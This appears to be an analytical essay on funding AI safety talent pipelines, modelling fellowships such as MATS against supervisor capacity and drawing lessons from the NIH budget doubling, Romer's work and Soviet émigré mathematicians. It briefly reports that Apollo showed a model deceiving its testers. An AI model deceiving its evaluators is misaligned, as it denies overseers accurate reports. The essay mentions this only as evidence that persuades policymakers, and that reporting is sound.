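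*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that, by several measures, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not quickly enough for the rising stakes. That counts against the bleakest view of company safety work, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from safety teams. Habryka thinks very little did. He claimed in late 2025 that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's models, and that the world would therefore look much the same if nobody had done applied safety work. Another reader asked whether he had evidence beyond a single investigation into whether chatbots encourage psychosis. The comparison also doesn't rule out that Moonshot borrowed methods that safety researchers elsewhere had published, in which case the similarity would show that their work had spread.

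The advantages of working inside an AI company also have limits. Some company researchers told Transformer that they have little more access to frontier models than academics do. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A team under such review may still influence its own company, but other researchers learn less from its work.

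Following MATS alumni for five or ten years would be more useful than recording where they work now. A useful study would record what each person built or published, whether other companies adopted it, whether it delayed or changed a release, and why people left. No data that detailed appears to be public. Ngo's history covers a few prominent researchers rather than a typical group of entrants.

If independent organisations have few vacancies, most additional fellows who find research jobs will find them at AI companies. A donor who wants to avoid that should fund nonprofits to create research jobs, at salaries high enough to keep people, before paying for more fellows. A donor who approves of company safety teams has less reason to worry about where fellows go, but could still ask why philanthropy should pay to recruit for very rich companies, some of which already run their own fellowships.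 Donors add most by funding what the companies won't, such as training people for government or for research that might embarrass a developer.

### Whether more technical research matters

The most sweeping objection appeared in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. A commenter, probably Habryka, said that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake and what might reduce the danger, which at present is mostly not technical work. The commenter thought that tools to help governments or companies coordinate could matter too, but that a little more technical alignment work was unlikely to make a big difference, apart from a few neglected kinds that deserve much more money. The commenter added that naming those kinds is risky because people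 redefine promising ideas to attract staff and funding.

The commenter was defending capacity-building against someone who wanted to do less of it. A funder who accepted the argument would train different people and expand different organisations, but would still have to decide whether to favour training or expansion. Bergal's list of projects already includes workshops for policymakers and journalists, writing and videos for new audiences, and events that bring together people who disagree about AI.

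Some technical research also improves public understanding. Habryka grants that safety researchers have produced evidence of how difficult alignment is. When Apollo shows that a model deceives its testers, a minister can grasp the result without knowing how the model works. A funder who accepts the argument might therefore keep paying for experiments that persuade outsiders and stop funding those that only other alignment researchers are likely to read about.

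Defenders of growth can accept that most extra research achieves little and still want more of it because, as Hobbhahn argued, nobody can identify the few important contributors in advance. If one in 100 additional researchers makes an important contribution, and each researcher costs $250,000, as in the earlier hypothetical, each important contribution would cost $25 million. That could be a bargain if one discovery made advanced AI much safer. Neel Nanda, who is sceptical of inexperienced founders, thinks most attempts to start interpretability organisations will fail. Kidd replied that Nanda is probably unusually good at spotting the hopeless ones but can still be wrong. He recalled that when he first invited Nanda to mentor at MATS, Nanda had published relatively little and done little mentoring. Kidd now considers him one of the most influential mentors in the field.

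This reply is weak because it applies to any kind of talent. If nobody can identify the best future researchers, nobody can identify the best future diplomats or writers either, so the uncertainty is no reason to favour research. The reply also depends on the rare important contributors needing the programme. Some would enter the field anyway, and a larger intake might mostly add people with less than a one-in-100 chance of making an important contribution.

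The case for more researchers also depends on how much technical work remains. Writing *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a long 2026 assessment, made its author keener to mentor newcomers and help the field grow. People who think there is a lot of useful work left will want more researchers to do it, while those who think the work will come too late, or that companies will ignore it, will want policy instead.

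Policy and public outreach can also backfire. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes Ngo's list of current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes, which includes trying to make the US government take advanced AI much more seriously. One of his commenters thought that drawing attention to the importance of advanced AI would inevitably lead some people to race towards it. A funder who stops paying for research because it might speed up AI should also consider whether a campaign might do the same.

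Someone could compare the two directly by tracing what persuaded the people who made a series of decisions that plausibly reduced risk, such as a law or a delayed release. Habryka and Kidd came closer to a test when they disagreed about the seven organisations that Kidd credits Halcyon Futures with helping. Kidd was excited about them. Habryka was much more pessimistic and offered to bet on how they would turn out, with a small panel judging after five years. Another commenter was excited about two of the seven, quite negative about one and unsure about the rest.

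## A model of when each kind of spending helps

Training another alignment researcher achieves little if nobody has time to supervise them, and paying for another supervisor adds no junior researchers if nobody suitable applies to join the team. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, helps show where a field changes from one situation to the other.

### Vacancies and applicants

The field in the model has *S* senior researchers, who can each supervise *k* juniors, and it employs *J* juniors. Each year a share *g* of the juniors become supervisors, a share *d* of each group leaves, and *N* trained people apply for junior posts. Next year's number of supervisors is

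*S′* = (1 − *d*)*S* + *gJ*

These supervisors have room for *kS′* juniors. Of this year's juniors, (1 − *d* − *g*)*J* will still be juniors next year, so the number of vacancies is

*V* = *kS′* − (1 − *d* − *g*)*J*

The field hires whichever is smaller, *N* or *V*.

Take 150 supervisors with three juniors each, so 450 juniors, and set both *g* and *d* at 10%. Next year 135 of the supervisors remain and 45 juniors join them, making 180. They have room for 540 juniors and already have 360, which leaves 180 vacancies. The effect of spending then depends entirely on how many people apply:

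| Change | Extra hires with 1,000 applicants | Extra hires with 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| One more trained applicant | 0 | 1 |
| One more supervisor next year | 3 | 0 |
| Every supervisor takes four juniors instead of three | 180 | 0 |

If employers have 180 places and 1,000 people apply, 820 of them find no job. If only 100 apply, employers can't fill 80 of the places, and giving them more money to hire repeats a mistake that the economist Paul Romer saw in American science policy.

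*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* counts a recruited friend's whole career as a gain. That is right if the field has 100 applicants, but if it has 1,000, the friend either finds no job or takes one that somebody else would have had. However, if the friend can supervise as well as the recruiter can, he opens three junior places without taking one, and the multiplier is larger than Bergal claims.

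The estimates of two to eight fellows for each new post suggest that alignment is closer to the case with 1,000 applicants. However, *N* should include only applicants whom employers would accept. If employers would accept one in ten, a field with 1,000 applicants is equivalent in the model to a field with 100, but with 900 more people disappointed. In the example, which kind of spending helps more changes when employers would accept 18% of applicants.

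Mentors in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme assessed 56 fellows and thought that 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year. At that rate, the model's employers would have 410 acceptable applicants for 180 vacancies. But the mentors were predicting the success of people they had chosen and taught. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes fellowships that leave places empty, which suggests that acceptable applicants are scarcer. Zurek still thinks new training programmes would be useful if they aim at more senior people or at the remaining gaps. In the model, a course that turns an experienced manager into a supervisor within a year raises *S*, as a grant to expand an organisation does.

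Rejected applicants also accumulate. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives the example of 500 new PhDs a year competing for 100 jobs, which could leave 2,000 people still looking after five years. At MATS, 26% of applicants are returning applicants. If people rejected this year made up the same share of next year's 1,000 job applicants, those 260 people would outnumber the 216 vacancies that the model produces next year. Employers could then fill every vacancy even if a funder stopped all training for a year, but only with people they had already turned down.

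### How fast the field can grow

When supervisors have no spare places, *J* equals *kS*. Putting that into the first equation gives *S′* = (1 − *d* + *gk*)*S*, so the field grows each year by

*gk* − *d*

In the example that is 0.1 × 3 − 0.1, or 20%. The number of applicants does not appear in the formula, so training more people can't make the field grow faster as long as enough of them apply to fill the vacancies. (The result is close to the 21% that McAleese measured, but many other combinations of numbers would have given it too.)

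| Assumption | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 20% |
| Twice as many applicants | 20% |
| Half as many people leave (*d* = 5%) | 25% |
| Four juniors per supervisor | 30% |
| Juniors become supervisors faster (*g* = 15%) | 35% |

Growth depends on *g* multiplied by *k*, so giving each supervisor more people is a risky way to expand. A supervisor with four juniors has less time for each, and they may take longer to become independent. If *k* rises from three to four but *g* falls from 10% to 7.5%, the field gets a one-off increase in places and then grows at 20% as before. Jacobs (2024), in *Safety in numbers?*, recalls a colleague's complaint that large university laboratories look productive and attract ever more money even when their output per person is low. An alignment organisation could impress its funders in the same way while producing few new supervisors.

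The model also treats all supervisors alike, but a new one will usually start with one or two juniors, so three extra hires is probably too many to expect in her first year. When MATS divided its places among mentors, it expected that one fellow with a new mentor would sometimes be worth more than an eighth with an experienced one.

A more serious weakness is that, in the model, every junior who becomes a supervisor automatically gets the money for a team. If 10% of supervisors leave each year, a supervisor stays for ten years on average and produces three new supervisors in that time. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* applies a similar measure to universities and reports between five and ten new PhDs for each faculty place in most of the engineering disciplines it covers, which gives a PhD roughly a 10% to 20% chance of getting one. Engineering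 departments have enough people who could supervise but too few posts for them. If money for new teams ran out, alignment would have the same problem, and donors could help most by funding salaries.

### What a larger pool of applicants is worth

Even when 1,000 people are competing for 180 places, an extra applicant has some value, because employers with more applicants can choose better ones. The model so far leaves out this benefit. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution and employers can rank everyone perfectly. If they fill 180 places from 1,000 applicants, the people they hire will average 1.46 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. With 2,000 applicants, the average rises to 1.80.

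Employers can't rank people perfectly. If their screening has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, both gains halve, to 0.73 and 0.90.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for AI safety. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6. Each estimate rests on only 55 to 67 fellows, and fitting several factors to so few people makes the predictions look better than they are. But MATS had ratings only for people it admitted, and applications would probably predict ratings better across the whole pool, where people differ more.

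Mentors' ratings are also an uncertain measure of ability. MATS found that ratings on four qualities mostly reflected one overall impression. Reviewers also graded fellows' research plans, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared those grades with the mentors' ratings. The correlation was 0.23 in the earliest cohort, then 0.11, then 0.06. The grades had almost no relation to whether fellows later published.

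The value of better hires depends on how much people's output differs. If the standard deviation of output is half the average applicant's output, doubling the applicants from 1,000 to 2,000 makes the 180 hires about 6% more productive. This adds as much output as hiring 11 more people of the usual standard. Four extra supervisors would create room for 12 more hires.

Employers could get the same improvement from the original 1,000 applicants by raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.62. The four-week trials that some of MATS's interviewees wanted might do that. *Economic value of HPC experience for new STEM professionals*, which is mainly about experience with supercomputers, argues that universities should train more PhDs than they need and choose among them once they have done research, because entrance test scores predict poorly who will succeed as a researcher. A fellowship similarly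 gives employers research to judge applicants by, so it is more useful to them than a course that only adds applicants.

A larger pool is worth more if a few people do most of the valuable work. Commenting on its summer 2023 cohort, MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows would account for most of the programme's impact. The ML4Good organiser similarly expected his best three participants to outdo the other twelve combined. His guess fits well with a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of one, in which the best fifth of people do 56% of the work. If screening scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of a person's output, doubling the pool raises the combined output of the hires by 18%. This is worth as much as 33 more people, or 11 more supervisors.

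Both calculations assume that the second thousand applicants are as good as the first. They probably won't be if programmes have already recruited the people easiest to interest, or if expansion means admitting people programmes now reject. The gain also disappears if the extra trainees would have applied for the jobs anyway.

Evidence that a larger pool has improved the people at the top is hard to find. MATS reports that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which doesn't fit well with Kidd's statement that they had improved. MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. But stable ratings are weak evidence either way, because mentors may be comparing fellows with others they have seen recently. MATS had 429 applicants for 63 places in winter 2023–24, or about seven per place, and more than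 17 per offer in summer 2026. With a correlation of 0.5, this increase should have raised fellows' average quality by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, too little to notice without a consistent test.

### Mentors' time

Fellows and junior staff need guidance from the same people. Suppose a supervisor has 12 hours a week for supervision and gives each junior four, so she can take three. Each junior then uses 200 hours over 50 weeks. Fellows at MATS in winter 2023–24 reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them (the median was two). At the average rate, a fellow uses 30 hours over ten weeks, which is 15% of the time needed to supervise a junior for a year.

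If the model's own 180 supervisors train all 1,000 applicants, they spend 30,000 hours doing so, which reduces the number of vacancies from 180 to 30. They could hire more people by training fewer applicants, up to a maximum of about 157 hires when they train just enough people to fill the remaining vacancies.

The field loses less than this suggests, because fellows also do research. Ten weeks is a fifth of a working year, so a fellow does roughly a fifth of a junior's work while using 15% of a junior's supervision. In effect, supervisors have replaced permanent juniors with temporary ones. But with 150 fewer juniors to promote, the field has 201 supervisors the following year instead of 216, and it loses most of what the fellows learned when they leave.

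The time mentors spend on fellows may also come from work other than managing their own staff. In the same programme, 95% of mentors said that one more fellow would have slowed progress on their own projects. For them, training takes time from senior research, which the model leaves out. If a mentor's company won't let her hire, taking a fellow doesn't remove a junior job, and some mentors would otherwise have taught on another programme. Mentors also reported becoming 18% better at mentoring on average, so they may be able to manage more staff later.

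MATS said mentor time was its limiting constraint, yet that winter it couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. So a lack of money was limiting training, even though each additional fellow left mentors less time for research.

MATS is now moving to three fellowships a year. With 120 fellows in each, they would use about 10,800 hours of mentoring a year at the old average, as much as 54 permanent juniors in the example. Kairos has concentrated on programmes that cost little for each additional participant, including SPAR. SPAR's participants need mentors too, so a programme that costs its funder little can still use a lot of the field's mentoring time.

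Research managers can save supervisors time. In winter 2023–24, MATS gave most fellows weekly meetings with a research manager, who reported the fellows' progress and problems to their mentor. The median mentor gained four productive hours, apparently over the whole programme. Mentors had about three fellows each and spent roughly 60 to 90 hours on them in total, so the saving was around 5%. If *k* rose by 5%, the model's supervisors could take 27 more juniors. A manager who helped ten supervisors would add only one or two of those places.

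This is the best available evidence on how much supervision time a research manager frees, and it is discouraging. But MATS's managers worked with each fellow for only a few months, and some of their work was coaching that mentors would not otherwise have provided. A permanent manager inside an organisation could take over more of the supervision. Fellows also valued the help even where it saved their mentors no time, and the median fellow reported gaining ten productive hours.

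### When trainees become supervisors

Some trainees later supervise others, as Marius Hobbhahn now does at MATS. In the model, half of all juniors become supervisors, after five years on average, and the other half leave before doing so.

This is a good reason to train people when places are empty, but not when 1,000 people are competing for 180 places, because an extra applicant who doesn't lead to an extra hire doesn't lead to an extra supervisor either. Vacancies grow by 20% a year, so they take ten years to exceed 1,000. If the number of applicants grows at the same rate, vacancies never catch up.

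Adding a supervisor has a much larger long-term effect, because some of her juniors become supervisors and take on juniors of their own. With plenty of applicants, one extra supervisor leads to about six extra supervisors and 19 extra juniors after ten years. Counting everyone's time equally, this adds nearly 15 person-years of work over the first three years and 104 over the first ten. How much of that work matters depends on how many years remain before AI systems can do the research themselves.

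A field that neglects training eventually stops growing. With only 100 applicants a year, the field in the example levels off at 1,000 people, because a tenth of them leave each year and the new hires only replace those who left. An extra hire then adds 2.7 years of work over three years and 6.5 over ten.

Training also has to start before the vacancies appear. Someone who takes a first course this year may not apply for a research job for three years, when the model has 311 vacancies instead of 180. A funder should compare the number of people starting courses now with the number of jobs likely to exist when they finish.

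### Comparing the next dollar

A funder seldom knows whether applicants or places will be scarcer. Let *p* be the probability that employers will have too few acceptable applicants. Let *T* be what training costs for each additional year of junior work when a place is waiting, and *E* the cost of opening one junior place for a year when acceptable applicants are waiting. The junior's salary is the same in both cases, so it can be left out. A dollar spent on training is expected to produce more junior work if *T*/*p* is less than *E*/(1 − *p*), which is the same as

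*p* > *T* / (*T* + *E*)

The hypothetical fellowship produced an additional researcher for $125,000 if half its graduates would have entered the field anyway. A junior in the model stays in that role for five years on average, so *T* is $25,000. If the hypothetical research manager makes room for six juniors, *E* is about $33,000, and training is the better use of the next dollar when *p* is above 43%. If the manager makes room for only two, *E* is $100,000 and training is better when *p* is above 20%.

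So a funder who believes places are probably scarcer than applicants can still reasonably pay for training, as long as opening places is expensive. But the result depends heavily on the share of fellows who would have entered anyway. If that share is 90%, *T* rises to $125,000, and the two thresholds become 79% and 56%.

Programmes can also lower *T* by spending less on each fellow. MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 for winter 2023–24, which let it accept about 18 more people. In a survey, its alumni said they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour on average, but the survey did not include people who had stayed away because of the pay.

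The rule leaves out the two effects that an additional fellow has when applicants are already plentiful. The fellow gives employers more choice, which adds the equivalent of 0.01 to 0.03 of a hire in the examples above. Mentoring the fellow uses as much as 0.15 of a junior place. The mentoring effect is much larger unless mentors take the time from something less useful or the fellow does good research during the programme.

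The rule also applies only to small amounts of money, because spending changes *p*. Opening enough places would turn a surplus of applicants into a shortage. But to employ the 820 people left over in the example, the field would need 273 more supervisors, and it now has only 180. A donor who tried to hire them all at once would mostly move supervisors between organisations or promote people too early.

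The rule would give firmer advice if somebody measured the following:

- **Why posts stay empty.** A funder could ask 30 employers to record, for each vacancy, whether they lacked a supervisor, an acceptable candidate or the money. This would be cheap and would say more about *p* than another count of applicants.
- **How many juniors a senior researcher can supervise well.**
- **How quickly juniors become supervisors, and how many people leave.**
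- **How many different people apply for jobs each year, and how many of them employers would accept.** *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no reliable count even of the people who already work in the field in 2026.
- **How many trainees would have entered anyway.** In winter 2023–24, 24% of MATS fellows said that without the programme they would probably have spent those months on alignment research with no mentor, and 13% with one. Their answers covered a single winter, not a career.
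- **How well employers' screening predicts good research, and how much the best researchers' output differs from the average.**
- **What mentors would have done with the hours they spend on fellows.** MATS asked its mentors about their own projects. It would also need to know how many of them could have hired and supervised another employee.

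## What happened when other sciences expanded

Governments were choosing between training researchers and paying for research jobs long before anyone funded alignment, and economists have studied several cases in which a science quickly expanded one but not the other. Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001) examines this choice for American science as a whole. Romer thought the US government had spent twenty years subsidising demand for scientists, through tax credits and grants to firms, without checking whether there were more scientists to hire.

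### Romer's case for supply

Leaving equipment aside, spending on research is the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. A subsidy lets every firm spend more, so every firm tries to hire. If the number of researchers can't change, firms can only hire from each other, and the whole subsidy goes to higher salaries. Each firm that hires someone will think its subsidy has worked, but the country gets no more research.

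The same thing could happen to a donor. Suppose alignment nonprofits employ 200 researchers at $150,000 each, and a donor raises their combined payroll by a fifth, or $6 million a year. If nobody new is available, pay rises to $180,000 and the field still has 200 researchers. If a 10% pay rise is enough to attract newcomers, the nonprofits can employ 218 people, and each of the extra 18 costs the donor about $330,000 a year.

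American universities awarded about as many computer science degrees in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, despite the arrival of the personal computer and the internet. Romer gives several reasons why universities were slow to produce more scientists. His research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for application materials, and none sent information about what graduates earned, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools sent it straight away. Students who don't know what a career pays can't respond when its pay rises. Universities with a fixed number of staff in other subjects also had a reason to discourage students from switching to science. At 21 selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English.

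He proposed paying universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree. He also wanted to offer promising school-leavers $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, at any institution they chose, if they first took a science degree. The government would choose the recipients by lottery so that it could compare their careers with those of the people who missed out. It would end the scheme if it made no difference. Kidd declined to run a similar lottery at MATS.

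Some of Romer's figures suggest that the supply of researchers was not fixed. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens earning doctorates in natural science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Romer treats this as a sign that American undergraduate education was failing. But a funder who doesn't mind where researchers come from would say that research funding had attracted more of them.

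It had also attracted them to the wrong jobs. Romer thought the growth in doctorates came from university research grants, which paid students to work as research assistants and prepared them mainly for academic careers. The number of recent graduates working in universities rose from about 17,000 in the early 1980s to 23,000 in 1995, but the number with faculty jobs stayed at roughly 8,500. Romer therefore wanted more people with some graduate training whom companies could use, rather than more people preparing to become professors.

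### How much of a subsidy goes into pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, measured how scientists' pay changed with federal research spending. This spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that the increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. This makes it more likely that the defence money was responsible.

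Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30% to 50% too high. Even a correction that large would leave at least two-thirds of the estimated effect, so his results support a milder version of Romer's argument. He also found that firms without government money had to pay their scientists more, which reduced the research they could afford.

AI companies push up pay in alignment, as the US government did for scientists in Goolsbee's data. They hire with their own money, and nonprofits must match their offers or fail to hire. A donor who pays for higher salaries at nonprofits may only be offsetting part of this disadvantage. This can still be worthwhile if it keeps a good researcher at an independent organisation, but it does not add anyone to the field.

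Romer's argument applies much better to senior alignment researchers than to juniors. Training a physicist takes many years, whereas alignment fellowships last a few months and already attract thousands of applicants. An employer who wants more juniors can probably find applicants without raising pay. But few people can set a research direction in alignment, and a fellowship won't produce many more of them within a year or two. If several nonprofits receive money for senior hires at once, they will likely spend much of it bidding for the same people.

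Another difference between alignment and other sciences favours grants to employers. Romer notes that equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending, so universities had little to spend extra money on except people. Alignment researchers can use much more computing power than most of them have. MATS, for example, budgets more for a fellow's computing than for the fellow's stipend. A grant can therefore increase alignment research even if it adds no researchers. Romer would say that a donor who wants this should pay for the computing directly, which is cheaper than a general grant that also pushes up salaries.

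### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of basic biological research, from about $14 billion a year to $27 billion. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, research funding rose by 76% in those five years, after rising by 40% in the previous ten. The government then let the budget stagnate, and by 2007 rising research costs had reduced its value by about 11%.

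Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, examined who benefited. Laboratories took on many more postdocs, who have a doctorate and do research in temporary posts. The number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. When the growth stopped, scientists sent the NIH more applications for its main research grant, and it made fewer awards:

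| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from scientists without a previous grant | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.1% | 23.6% |

The success rate fell by 28% for newcomers and by 33% for previously funded scientists, so newcomers did not fare worse on this measure. But a first grant allows a young scientist to run a laboratory instead of working in someone else's or leaving research. People who became postdocs during the boom also faced more competitors than earlier postdocs did. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought no more than 20% to 30% of the larger number in the 2000s could expect academic research posts.

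This trend began before the doubling. Scientists aged 35 or under received 22% of these grants in 1980 and only 3% in 2005, mostly because of long-term changes in how laboratories worked. Freeman and Van Reenen criticise the NIH for not using its large increase in funding to improve young scientists' prospects.

The extra research is also hard to find. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, with no obvious jump. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a study that compared scientists who just won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who just missed one. It found that a grant had only a small effect on publications, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Thomas-Walters proposes the same method for fellowships. Some of the scientists who just missed a grant may have found money elsewhere, and papers may have improved in ways that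 a count doesn't measure, so the doubling could still have produced more and better science. Freeman and Van Reenen accept this but think steadier growth would have produced more.

Their explanation for the crash comes from the way firms invest in factories, and it does not require a budget cut. A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% of them each year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 researchers in five years, it must recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. In the sixth year it needs only 100 to stay at that size, so about two-thirds of its training places are surplus even though the field has not shrunk. If the growth takes ten years, recruitment peaks at 195 and then falls by about half. Slower growth also causes less disruption, because opening five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one.

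A decade later, *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) argued that biologists had built their careers on the assumption that funding would always grow. Trainees did most of the research, so a successful scientist trained far more people than were needed to replace her. By 2014 there were more than 40,000 postdocs. On average, scientists with doctorates were 37 when they got their first tenure-track job and almost 42 when they won their first NIH grant. Scientists spent much of their time applying for money and chose safe projects that would give results quickly, which is also Ngo's complaint about the fellowship projects he saw.

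Poor prospects didn't reduce the number of people entering biology either. Alberts and colleagues attribute this partly to applicants from countries where prospects were worse, and partly to the appeal of the work. Alignment attracts people for both reasons, and many of them also think humanity's survival may depend on the work. Programmes therefore can't expect fewer people to enter the field just because there are too few jobs.

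Someone who finds no alignment job after a fellowship is in a much better position than a 37-year-old biologist. The fellow has spent only a few months in the programme, may still be a student, and can often find other work in technology. AI companies would also keep hiring safety researchers if donations stopped. But independent organisations rely on a small number of funders, as biologists rely on the NIH, and such funding can disappear suddenly, as it did when FTX collapsed in 2022.

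The warning about growing too quickly therefore still applies to nonprofits and fellowships. A funder who plans to double spending should first decide how long the growth will last and estimate how many trainees the field will need afterwards. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to every grant for a reserve that supports researchers when spending levels off. Alignment nonprofits could hold such reserves too, although a donor who thinks the next few years matter most may not want to leave money unspent.

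Alberts and colleagues wanted fewer people to start doctorates and laboratories to employ more staff scientists. These are permanent researchers who can train newcomers and take over some of the management. Laboratories had avoided hiring them because trainees were cheaper. Alignment organisations have a similar incentive, since a donor usually pays a fellow's stipend while an employer has to find the money for a research manager's salary. Donors who want organisations to employ more permanent staff who can supervise should make funding for those posts as easy to obtain as funding for fellows.

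### Soviet mathematicians in America

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary (2012). They needed no training or supervision, and they knew theorems and methods that were new to many American mathematicians. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis called the early visits "fantastic".

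*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, compares Americans in subjects where Soviet mathematicians were strong with Americans in subjects where they were not, before and after 1992. This comparison was possible because the two countries had specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Americans had also chosen their subjects without knowing that Soviet competitors would soon arrive.

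The American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive. They were less likely to write a very influential paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked in the Soviet specialities did worse, and their losses outweighed the gains. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole had grown much.

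The émigré mathematicians illustrate Thomas-Walters's fear about placement figures. Anyone counting émigrés with jobs in American universities would have concluded that mathematics had gained hundreds of first-rate researchers, but the gain in published work was close to zero because universities had limited posts and journals had limited pages. Comparisons between countries suggest that both limits mattered, since mathematicians could face more competition in journals even if few émigrés had moved to their country.

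Alignment is less likely to be so crowded, because the number of jobs is growing, companies can create more without asking a university, and researchers can publish online without waiting for a journal. Published papers are also a poor measure of success in alignment. If a newcomer finds a way to detect deception reliably, it hardly matters that three established researchers published less that year. But newcomers to alignment need supervision, which the émigrés did not. If fully trained mathematicians added little to the total when posts were scarce, beginners will find it even harder to add much when supervisors are scarce.

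Borjas and Doran also show that crowding depends on what the new people work on. Americans in subjects with few Soviet competitors largely avoided it, so a mathematics department that hired an émigré in a neglected subject would have displaced less existing work. Similarly, another fellow in a popular area such as interpretability is more likely to compete with existing researchers for jobs and readers than one who brings knowledge of, for example, computer security. Funders could start asking training programmes what their fellows will work on and how many people already work on it.

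### How many successors a professor trains

*Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson, 2013) found that an American engineering professor produces, on average, 7.8 new PhDs over a career. If the number of professorships stays the same, only one of those 7.8, or 12.8%, can become a professor. A similar calculation in *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) found about one tenure-track post for every 6.3 biomedical PhDs.

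Discover's *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates* points out that many graduates don't want to be professors, so more than one graduate per professor may be healthy. Nobody in that debate had estimated how many opt out. The 12.8% also assumes that universities stop growing. If the number of engineering professorships doubled over a career, about two of the 7.8 graduates could become professors.

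With three cohorts a year, an alignment mentor at MATS who took an average share of the fellows would train 18 people in five years, more than twice as many as an engineering professor trains in a career. At McAleese's figure of 21% annual growth, the number of technical jobs would grow only about 2.6-fold in that time.

The two reproduction numbers measure different things, because a fellow after ten weeks is looking for a first job, not the mentor's post. Companies can also employ people that nonprofits have no room for. Even so, short training makes a surplus easier to create, because a programme can double its output within a year, while a junior takes several years to learn to supervise. Short training also makes a surplus easier to correct. A fellowship can admit fewer people next season, provided its funders don't judge it by how many people it trains, while a university that admits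 too many doctoral students is committed to them for years.

The universities' experience also suggests that alignment programmes would learn more from counting how many former fellows now supervise others than from counting how many people their mentors have trained. Funders could then see whether training was relieving the shortage of supervisors or only adding to the number of people waiting for one.

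### What happens when senior researchers leave

Kidd and Teichman's interviewees think senior people are what alignment lacks most. A senior scientist's effect on other researchers is hard to measure, because good researchers tend to work with each other. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, addressed this problem by studying 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

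The loss per coauthor adds up because eminent scientists have many collaborators. The study covered 8,220 coauthors, according to a UC San Diego press release. If all of them were coauthors of the 112 scientists who died, each of those scientists had about 73, and each death led to a loss equal to the output of roughly four to six average coauthors, on top of the dead scientist's own work. Coauthors whose research was closest to the dead scientist's lost the most output, while working in the same place made less difference.

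In a later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found a benefit that partly offsets this loss. They followed the subfields of 452 academic life scientists who died early. After the deaths, collaborators published far fewer papers in those subfields, but other scientists published 8.6% more. Many of these other scientists were new to the subfield, and their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. An eminent scientist may therefore help close colleagues while discouraging outsiders with different ideas.

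These two findings support paying well to keep a good senior researcher in alignment, but they also give some weight to Wentworth's worry that established people can narrow the field. Alignment is so small that a few mentors and grantmakers can influence what a large share of newcomers work on. But it has had much less time than the life sciences to form settled schools, and newcomers can publish without anyone's permission. A funder could help keep experienced people in the field and limit the narrowing by supporting senior researchers who disagree with each other, including a few whom the leading fellowships would not choose as mentors.

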